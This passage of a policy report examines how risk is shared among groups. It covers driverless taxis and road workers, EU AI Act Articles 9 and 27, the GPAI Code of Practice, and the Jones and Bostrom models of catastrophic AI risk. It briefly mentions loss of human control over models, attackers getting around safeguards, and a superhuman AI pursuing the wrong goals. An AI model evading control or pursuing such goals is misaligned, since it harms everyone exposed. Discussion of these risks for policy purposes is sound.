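| Pedestrians | 35 | 10 | −71% |
| Cyclists | 25 | 8 | −68% |
| Road workers | 2 | 6 | +200% |
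| Total | 362 | 84 | −77% |

The operator can truthfully announce a 77% reduction in total injuries while road workers face three times the risk they did before. Even if road workers were injured ten times as often as before, total injuries would still fall by 73%.

Publishing the figures by group would help, but so few injuries occur in a small group that the increase may take a long time to show. For example, the city might investigate only when so many road workers are injured that taxis with human drivers would injure that many less than 5% of the time.

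| Miles driven | Injuries expected with human taxis | Injuries expected with driverless taxis | Injuries needed to trigger an investigation | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 19% |
| 100 million | 2 | 6 | 6 | 55% |
| 300 million | 6 | 18 | 11 | 97% |

If driverless taxis tripled the risk to road workers, the city would probably miss it after 25 million miles. It would almost certainly notice after 300 million miles, which would take a fleet driving four million miles a week nearly a year and a half. By then about 18 road workers would have been injured, 12 more than with human-driven taxis.

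Waiting for injuries is therefore a poor way to protect a small group. The city could instead count incursions into construction zones, which are more frequent and usually hurt nobody. California did roughly this when it acted on incursions without waiting for an injury. The city could also use incursions to decide when to lift the ban. For example, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake to show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one construction zone in 10,000. It could collect many of these encounters with a human supervisor at the wheel, although staged encounters would be weaker evidence than real ones.

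### Three tests for the decision

A regulator could require driverless taxis to reduce total harm, to leave no group worse off, or to make every exposed group better off. Each test is harder to pass than the one before.

Waymo's taxis pass the test of total harm for injuries on city streets, unless they add far more driving than they replace. Their effect on deaths remains uncertain, though a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injure or kill someone is encouraging. This test also favours early approval. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that people remain exposed to human driving if cars that are already somewhat safer are held back in the hope of better ones.

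The other two tests require an answer for each group.

| Group | Evidence about injury | Worse off? | Better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 95% fewer airbag deployments in the taxi | No | Yes, and they chose the ride |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 82% to 93% fewer injury crashes | No | Yes, if the taxis replace human driving |
| People in other cars | 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, 48% fewer from behind | Probably not | Yes, unless the taxis drive many extra miles |
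| Road workers and emergency crews | No usable rate; repeated incursions on freeways | Unknown | Fewer crashes to attend, but perhaps more danger at work |
| Taxi drivers | Presumably the same as other motorists | Yes, if lost income counts | Unlikely |

The operator isn't in the table because it is a company and can't be injured. It earns the fares, so it has a reason to treat the "unknown" as a "no".

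If only injuries count as harm, Waymo passes the test that no group is worse off on city streets, for every group with usable figures. If lost income also counts, Waymo fails because of taxi drivers, but almost any invention that replaces someone's work would fail too. It seems better to use the test for injuries and deal with lost income separately, since improving the software would not restore drivers' fares.

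Driverless taxis come close to meeting the strictest test. Pedestrians who never ride in one still benefit, because the taxi is less dangerous than the car it replaces, whereas the villagers in the earlier heating example bore a risk and got nothing in return. The road workers are the exception, and the regulator needs better data on the risk to them before it can approve freeway driving.

### Whether avoided deaths can offset new ones

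Suppose taxis with human drivers would kill ten people in a city next year and driverless taxis would kill two. The two would probably not be among the ten. A driverless taxi might stop for a pedestrian whom a tired driver would have hit, then kill someone else in a situation that any human would have understood. Eight fewer people would die, but the families of the two could say that their relatives would have lived if the city had kept its human drivers.

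Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, held that a government may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition it called "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to refuse a licence. But the commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who had no part in creating them.

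The commission's answer to the apparent conflict between these rules depends on when the decision is made. They may seem to contradict each other because a positive balance weighs lives saved against lives lost. Before anyone knows who will be in a crash, programming that minimises the number of victims can be in everyone's interest, including the people it later fails to save. The commission compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It refused to conclude that a car may therefore kill one person to save several others. It couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can't save them all.

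This is close to the contractualist view that judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, and it has the same condition. The commission thought such programming could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Taken literally, that is too strict, because it would rule out Waymo's taxis for cutting injury crashes by 93% for pedestrians but 82% for motorcyclists. A more sensible condition is that nobody's risk should rise. The city's two deaths would then be tragic but compatible with a fair policy if the policy had lowered everyone's risk. But if both victims were road workers whose risk had tripled, their families would still have a justified complaint, despite the eight lives saved elsewhere.

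Airbags are a useful precedent. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags killed 320 people in the United States up to 2009 and saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Early designs endangered some occupants, such as those sitting too close or in the wrong position. Although airbags saved far more people than they killed, engineers still redesigned them, which reduced the risk to those occupants and kept the protection for everyone else.

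Regulators can often do the same with driverless taxis. Banning them from freeways protects road workers and keeps the safety gains on city streets. The ban's known drawbacks are slower journeys for passengers and less revenue for the operator, not deaths. If later evidence showed that driverless taxis also prevented many deaths on freeways, regulators would have to weigh those deaths against the danger to road workers. Even then, they should first ask whether the taxis could use freeways but avoid the stretches where people are working.

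## What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires the risk that remains in some AI systems to be acceptable. It doesn't specify who decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it doesn't require the risk to be acceptable for each group of exposed people. The main voluntary standards don't require acceptability for each group either.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

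The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. The measures must leave a residual risk, from each hazard and from the whole system, that "is judged to be acceptable".

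Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider does, because Article 9 gives it all the other tasks and most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems also certify their own compliance. A public authority can challenge the judgement later, but until then the company that earns money from the system decides how much risk other people should bear.

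The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, but the Act doesn't set those thresholds. The maker of hiring software, for example, has to decide before testing how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject.

Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for risks that design can't eliminate, and then give deployers information and training. Guide 51 uses the same order. The feasibility requirement doesn't mention cost, so on a literal reading a provider must include any safeguard that engineers know how to build. On that reading, the truck maker in the earlier port example would have to fit the £1.2 million sensors even where only ferry passengers were at risk, although under the British calculation the port could refuse them. The article is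 less strict elsewhere, where it says that measures must be "appropriate and targeted" and that providers should seek "an appropriate balance" when implementing them. Legal scholars disagree about whether this wording lets a provider weigh costs.

Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This limit is presumably meant to spare providers responsibility for problems that only the deployer controls, such as a hospital's shortage of pharmacists. Read literally, though, it excludes any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, and such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the system.

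Finally, providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. Suppose exam-marking software makes twice as many mistakes with 12-year-olds as with adults. The provider has to take this into account, but Article 9 sets no stricter limit for children and requires no separate judgement about the risk they face. This duty may not help the road workers endangered by driverless taxis at all, because they are mostly healthy adults, whom few people would call vulnerable even though they can't refuse the risk.

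### When the rules apply

Nobody has to comply with Article 9 of the EU AI Act yet, because the EU postponed it in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied six days later.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
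|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains Articles 9 and 27. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the extra time should let Europe's standards bodies finish the technical standards on how to comply. The new ban, which AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes, works more like the Delaney clause, because legislators decided that no level of this harm was acceptable and did not leave that judgment to the provider.

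### Why "as far as possible" was unworkable

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was stricter than the final text because it required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that nobody could follow this rule, because a provider can always take another precaution, such as testing a model on a million more records.

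The same words had already caused trouble in the rules for medical devices. An international standard had let manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. The Commission objected in 2010, and the standard was then clarified to say that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks without any regard to economics. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported that it no longer knew at what point manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep considering costs but to do so in a separate document, so the strict rule made decisions harder to inspect without removing cost from them.

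In practice, manufacturers stopped at the "state of the art", which seems to mean roughly what good companies in the industry already do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this would be a poor guide for AI, because the largest companies would set the standard for everyone. They cited Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI.

They preferred a test of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. It has four factors:

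- how likely the harm is
- how severe it would be
- what the precaution costs
- how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity

The last factor explains why nobody sets a speed limit of five kilometres an hour, although it would save lives. For the hospital, an automatic dose check would be a reasonable precaution because it is cheap and prevents deaths. A filter that deleted every mention of a drug would prevent the same deaths but leave the patients without medication instructions. Under the same test, a high remaining risk may be unacceptable if the system has little use, even after the provider has taken every possible precaution.

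Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised that a provider could use this flexibility to save money. They therefore wanted uncertainty to count in favour of caution, and suggested the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule as a compromise.

Even a well-designed test leaves value judgements to be made, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that engineers or standards bodies had the authority to make them. One such judgement is how much risk of discrimination loan applicants should bear so that a bank can lend more cheaply. The Commission had called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". Standards bodies consist mostly of people from industry and have little experience with human rights. Civil society groups can join some of them, but often lack the money, formal eligibility or influence to affect the result. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the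 people affected to have a say, and a regulator with political legitimacy to provide guidance.

Consultation alone is a weak remedy, because a provider that has heard from loan applicants can still ignore them unless a regulator checks what it did with their answers.

The European Parliament's 2023 draft came closest to what they wanted. The final text follows it only in part.

| Subject | Commission's draft | Parliament's draft | Final text |
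|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Reducing risk by design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Outside involvement in reducing risk | None | Experts and external stakeholders, "when relevant" | None |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |

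The legislators adopted Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but dropped most of the draft's references to reasonableness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the phrase was workable only if read together with those references. The legislators kept a few, such as the limit to reasonably foreseeable risks, but removed the word "reasonably" and the outside stakeholders from the judgement of acceptability. Providers could therefore face the same uncertainty as makers of medical devices. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also finds that further guidance is needed.

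Outsiders have some influence elsewhere, through the EU AI Act's Advisory Forum, which gives general advice but doesn't judge the risk from any particular product. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views.

### Who must be named in a rights assessment

The European Commission's *Article 27* comes closer to requiring a list of exposed groups. Some deployers must assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

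The deployer must name the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" where it will use the system, and then the specific risks of harm to each. The Act doesn't list these groups, so the deployer has to work out who they are. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the public authority that supervises the market.

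A public hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first would have to do this. It would probably list patients, and it might list separately those who can't describe their symptoms in the local language, since they face a greater risk of being put too far back in the queue. It could also list people waiting at home for an ambulance.

Article 27 has large exceptions. It applies only to the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, which doesn't include writing discharge instructions. It doesn't cover a private manufacturer that uses AI to reject job applicants, because the manufacturer provides no public service. It also exempts safety components in essential infrastructure, including heating supply, so if such a component ran the heating plant in the earlier example, the operator wouldn't have to list the villagers next door among the people likely to be affected.

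The deployer also doesn't have to consult the people affected. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests only that deployers "could involve" their representatives. Article 27 doesn't state how much risk is too much. A hospital that reported a serious danger to one group, along with a plan for handling complaints, would have completed its assessment, although other laws might still stop it from using the system.

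### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the models' advanced capabilities. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list and must show compliance in another way.

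The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a provider to look for risks and always examine these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of the four, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why they ensure that it is. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has fixed the problem, and it may have to withdraw a model already on sale.

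The provider must also add a safety margin. Suppose a provider decides that any model able to break into 50 of 100 test networks needs stronger safeguards, and its new model breaks into 42. If outsiders with better prompts raised earlier models' scores by up to ten after release, a margin of ten brings the new model's score to 52, so it needs the safeguards. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the test, that the test missed some of its abilities, and that attackers get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

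Providers therefore choose both the limit and the margin, and they do so differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it an important check that providers must define their criteria in advance, because this prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The check is limited, because a provider may already have some test results when it confirms its framework, which it must do within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It can also revise the framework later if it records how and why. That record is still valuable, because the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy.

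The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Code is also meant to divide power inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and giving assurance that the process works. A company can comply by ensuring that the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. This reduces one conflict of interest, but the public exposed to the risk has none of the four responsibilities. Consulting communities, including vulnerable groups, is listed as an optional research method. The provider must identify the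 "victim or affected group" when it reports a serious incident, but by then the harm has usually happened.

### What the voluntary standards add

Four other documents give more attention to affected people, but none of them is binding in itself:

- **NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*** (2023) is general guidance that leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk.
- **ISO/IEC 23894** (2023) adapts the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI.
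- **ISO/IEC 42005** (2025) explains how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and societies.
- **HUDERIA** (2024) is the Council of Europe's method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users judge a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can reverse it and how probable it is.

In the table, a "yes" for these four means a recommendation. For the EU rules it means a duty.

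| Document | List affected groups? | Consult them? | Assess each group separately? | Set a limit for each group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Only consider children and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, for some deployers | Optional | Yes, by naming the risks to each | No |
| Code of Practice | Only after a serious incident | Optional | No | No |
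| NIST | Yes, by recording effects on individuals and communities | As necessary, depending on the organisation's risk tolerance | Partly, when checking for bias | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Yes, as stakeholders | Yes | Partly, by separating effects on individuals, society and the business | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with benefits as well as harms | No |
| HUDERIA | Yes | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Yes, with attention to vulnerable people | No |

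The last column shows the gap in these requirements. An organisation could follow every document in the table, find that one group faces a far higher risk than the rest, record this and still go ahead.

Some other rules narrow the gap. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to report in their instructions, where appropriate, how well a system performs for specific groups on whom deployers will use it. This could reveal that the scan-reading model described earlier misses disease in 20% of patients with a rare condition. But it wouldn't cover bystanders, and the provider only has to disclose the figure, not keep it below a limit. Anti-discrimination laws protect people from unfair treatment based on characteristics such as race or sex, but living beside a heating plant isn't one of them. Liability law may help people after they are injured.

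### A clause that would close the gap

British safety regulators already set a separate limit for workers and the public, so the idea is not new. A clause for AI could read:

1. Before testing, the provider lists every group that the system could foreseeably harm, including people who never use it. For each group, it records what the members gain and whether they can refuse the risk.
2. Before seeing the results, the provider proposes the highest residual risk that each group may bear. People who gain nothing or can't refuse get a limit at least as strict as the one for willing users.
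3. A public authority hears representatives of the groups, adds any that the provider has missed, and approves or changes the limits.
4. The provider estimates the risk to each group. Where the estimate is uncertain, the highest credible figure must fall within the limit.
5. The provider may release the system only if it meets every limit. Gains to one group can't make up for exceeding another group's limit, unless the authority publishes exceptional reasons.

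With a limit of 0.5% for each group, the scan-reading model would fail, because its 20% miss rate for the rare condition is 40 times the limit. The provider couldn't exclude patients with the condition, since nobody knows who they are before the scan. It would have to improve the model or have a radiologist read the scans as well.

The third provision matters most because without it, a provider could define the groups so broadly that an average hid the people at high risk, or set a lenient limit for the villagers without ever showing it to them.

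### The case against such a clause

**Cost** is the most obvious objection. By the rule of three, a provider needs 600 cases without a failure to show that an error rate is below 0.5%. Showing this for each of 20 groups takes 12,000 cases, or 1,000 hours of work if an expert spends five minutes checking each one. A limit of one in 10,000 for each of the 20 groups would require 600,000 cases and 50,000 hours, which few small companies could afford. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a 2026 opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, already complains that the Act's high-risk rules can reach a firm of 50 people. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of failing a system that is within the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

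The authority could reduce the cost by requiring a separate group only where it has reason to expect a different risk, and by letting the provider retest a failed group once on new cases. It could also limit the clause to systems that can do serious harm. The clause would still make some useful products more expensive, and a few companies would give up. Their customers would bear part of that cost.

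Missing data is a harder problem, because money doesn't always solve it. Many companies don't know their users' race or disabilities, and European law restricts the collection of such information for good reasons. Bystanders leave no record in a chatbot's logs. Some groups are also too small to test. If only 200 people in Europe have a certain disease, a provider can't test its system on 600 of them. A strict authority would then have to refuse every system that might help these patients, which could leave them worse off than having no protective limit. For such groups, the authority should compare the system with the care they receive now, and could allow it under supervision while evidence accumulates. Bystanders have less to gain from going ahead, so when the missing evidence concerns them, it makes more sense to restrict the use until someone has measured the risk.

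The hardest problem is that some harms cannot be compared. A limit on deaths can be stated as a number, but nobody can say how many wrongly rejected job applicants equal one leaked medical record. d.pia.lab's *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (2025), a submission from a research group in Brussels, argues that even the notion of a risk to fundamental rights in Article 9 remains unclear.

Setting a separate limit for each group avoids part of this problem, because the regulator does not have to convert deaths, leaks and unfair rejections into a common unit, as it would if it added up all harms. But the limits may conflict. To check that hiring software treats disabled applicants fairly, a company may have to collect information about their disabilities, which increases the damage if someone steals the data. If no design meets both limits, the regulator must relax one or refuse the system, and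 it has no formula for choosing. It can at least put the choice to disabled applicants, who would bear both risks. When the two risks fall on different groups, neither group can properly speak for the other, so the regulator has to decide and give its reasons.

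## Weighing catastrophic risk when everyone is exposed

Separate risk limits for each group work when some people face more danger than others, but they do little about a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Some researchers think an AI far more capable than humans could cause one if it pursued the wrong goals. Nobody could opt out of that risk the way they can decline to ride in a driverless taxi. No victims or heirs would be alive to receive compensation, and regulators couldn't learn from the first accident as they did with aircraft and dams.

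The people who decide whether to take a catastrophic risk would die too, but this is a weak safeguard because some of them, like the executive in the earlier example, have far more to gain from the risk than most people. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble even more. This is because selfish people consider only the loss of their own lifetime, not the loss of every later generation.

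A 1% chance of extinction per year would expose each member of the public to 100 times the upper British limit of one in 10,000, which normally applies whatever the benefits. But advanced AI's possible benefits include fewer deaths from other causes. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each calculated how much extinction risk such benefits could justify.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and survival

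Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper with a journal version in 2024, imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but might end the world. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to use it:

consumption per person = *c*₀ × e^(*gT*)

chance of survival = e^(−*δT*)

Here *c*₀ is consumption today, *g* is the growth rate with AI, and *δ* is the chance of extinction per year of use. Jones sets *g* at 10%, five times America's long-run rate, and tries 1% and 2% for *δ*, values he describes as "completely made up".

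To weigh growth against death, Jones needs a price for a year of life. American figures put it at about $250,000, while the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If *v* stands for this ratio, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

*δ* × *v* < *g*

With a 1% risk, the cost is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12%, which exceeds the gain, and society should never switch the AI on.

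Even at 1%, society should stop at some point. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives become worth more dollars, so *v* rises. Once *v* reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as *η* does in the British distributional weights.

In Jones's model, a small difference in *γ* can greatly change the risk of extinction that society should accept. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. For the values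 of 1.3 and 1.5 that the British guidance cites, Jones's equations give acceptable risks of about 11% and 8%.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on how rich people already are. With *γ* at 2, someone on the average American income should accept up to 1.7% risk per year for 10% growth. Someone on half that income should accept up to 4%, and someone on twice the average only 0.8%. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If AI raised consumption only for the rich, the poor would have no reason to accept any risk.

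### Why longer lives change the result

When *γ* is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, death scores 0, average American life today scores 6, and life with unlimited consumption scores 7. Swapping a guaranteed 6 for a chance of 7 makes sense only if the risk of death is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, and allowing for this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

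Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones supposes that AI might halve the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept in each case.

| Value of *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer life | Unlimited consumption and longer life |
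|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, medical benefits account for nearly all the acceptable risk. By the same equations, halving mortality without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 25%. Anyone who uses Jones's model to defend a dangerous AI therefore has to show that the AI would lengthen lives, and that a safer, more specialised system couldn't do the same.

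Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added this option and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

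### Bostrom's case against long delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what people alive now would lose from a delay in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

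In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom doesn't call such risks acceptable all things considered, and he then asks whether people would do better to wait.

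Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die before the launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to:

(*m* − *m*₁) ÷ (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is a person's yearly chance of death before the launch, *m*₁ is that chance after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With 40 years left, *m* is 2.5%. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives 19% as the acceptable chance that launching kills everyone. People who start with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years, and those who start at 20% should wait eight months.

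The table applies the formula to people with different life expectancies, again with the risk falling by a tenth each year.

| Years left to live | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 8 | 54% | None |
| 1 | 90% | None |

If they consider only their own interests, the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Bostrom says the same of the poor and the miserable, who have less to lose, and points out that a policy giving extra weight to the worse off would favour an earlier launch. He answers the objection that people who have lived 70 years have already had a full life by saying that people in that position usually disagree. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent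 health.

The formula exaggerates the urgency because it assumes that the chance of death is the same every year. A healthy 20-year-old has only about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, and so has almost no personal reason to hurry. The death rate for the world as a whole is also lower than the formula assumes. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.8% of eight billion, a third of the rate Bostrom uses. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%. The death rate, and with it the acceptable risk, would rise during a long wait as today's population aged.

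In Bostrom's later models, safety work can speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. These models support reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full use. Across the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best pause for a system with an initial risk of 50% ranges from under four months to about four years.

A real pause might not go so well. It could come too early to be useful, push development towards militaries or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. Chips could also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended. For reasons like these, Bostrom draws no firm policy recommendation from the models.

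### What changes if future generations count

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who don't exist yet, but argued in earlier work that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. A rough count of lives shows how much this omission matters. A year's delay means about 62 million deaths, so if only today's eight billion people count, the delay has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and those count equally, a reduction of 0.06 points is enough.

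In Jones's model, though, putting more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk. With *γ* at 2, unlimited consumption and longer life, doing so raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. Without the longer lives, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The 91% figure compares AI now with no AI ever, so it is a reason not to give up advanced AI permanently, but it doesn't support launching it early. If society waited 20 years for a safer system, people born after that would still get the longer lives and would lose nothing from the delay.

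The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom, calls the conclusion abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom omits future generations and focuses on people's well-being rather than their actual preferences. Häggström expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

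Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised the related objection that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. This is slightly overstated, because even Bostrom's simplest formula requires a 3% chance of success, and medieval alchemists, for example, had no such chance. But the objection is right that counting only the living is troubling, because it allows any one generation to risk all later ones for its own benefit.

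Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a fuller moral view, and that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on distant descendants. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people, when asked plainly, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. But few parents would be indifferent to whether their children could have children. Most people probably give future generations some weight, so Bostrom's figures are too high as a guide to what they would accept.

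### What Australians told a survey

The University of Queensland asked 933 Australians about some of these trade-offs in 2025. The psychologist Michael Noetel reports the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). About 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay.

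Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life. The 20 years alone would justify a 33% risk in Bostrom's simplest model and about a 9% risk in Jones's. The ten-year delay also fails Bostrom's test, because about 620 million people would die of other causes in that time, while cutting extinction risk by 4.5 percentage points would save an expected 360 million people alive today.

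The respondents may have cared about future generations, or doubted that the benefits would arrive. They also gave up nothing by choosing safety. A patient with a year to live might answer differently if the delay were real. The survey shows that the public is divided about the 1% gamble but much more united in favour of waiting. Australians have also become warier of AI in general. The Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits* reports that 64% think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, up 12 points since 2024.

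### Checking the "4,000 times" comparison

Noetel also claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, and compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The article puts a passenger's risk of dying at one in 30 million per flight, and total aviation deaths at about 150 a year. It cites expert forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. These figures measure different things, so the ratio depends heavily on how we convert them. The table uses the 2% forecast and assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and is equally likely in each of 75 years.

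| Comparison | Flying | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight against the whole period to 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 600,000 |
| One year, for someone who takes ten flights | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 3,750 | 800 |
| Average deaths per year worldwide | 150 | 2.1 million | 14,000 |

The first row is plainly unfair because it compares a few hours with a lifetime. Noetel's figure seems to come from a calculation like the one in the third row. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, which matches the toll if five Dreamliners carrying about 330 people each crashed every day. Over 75 years, that is 45 million deaths, or 0.6% of the world's population. A 2% chance of catastrophe would give the same expected number of deaths if the catastrophe killed a little over a quarter of humanity.

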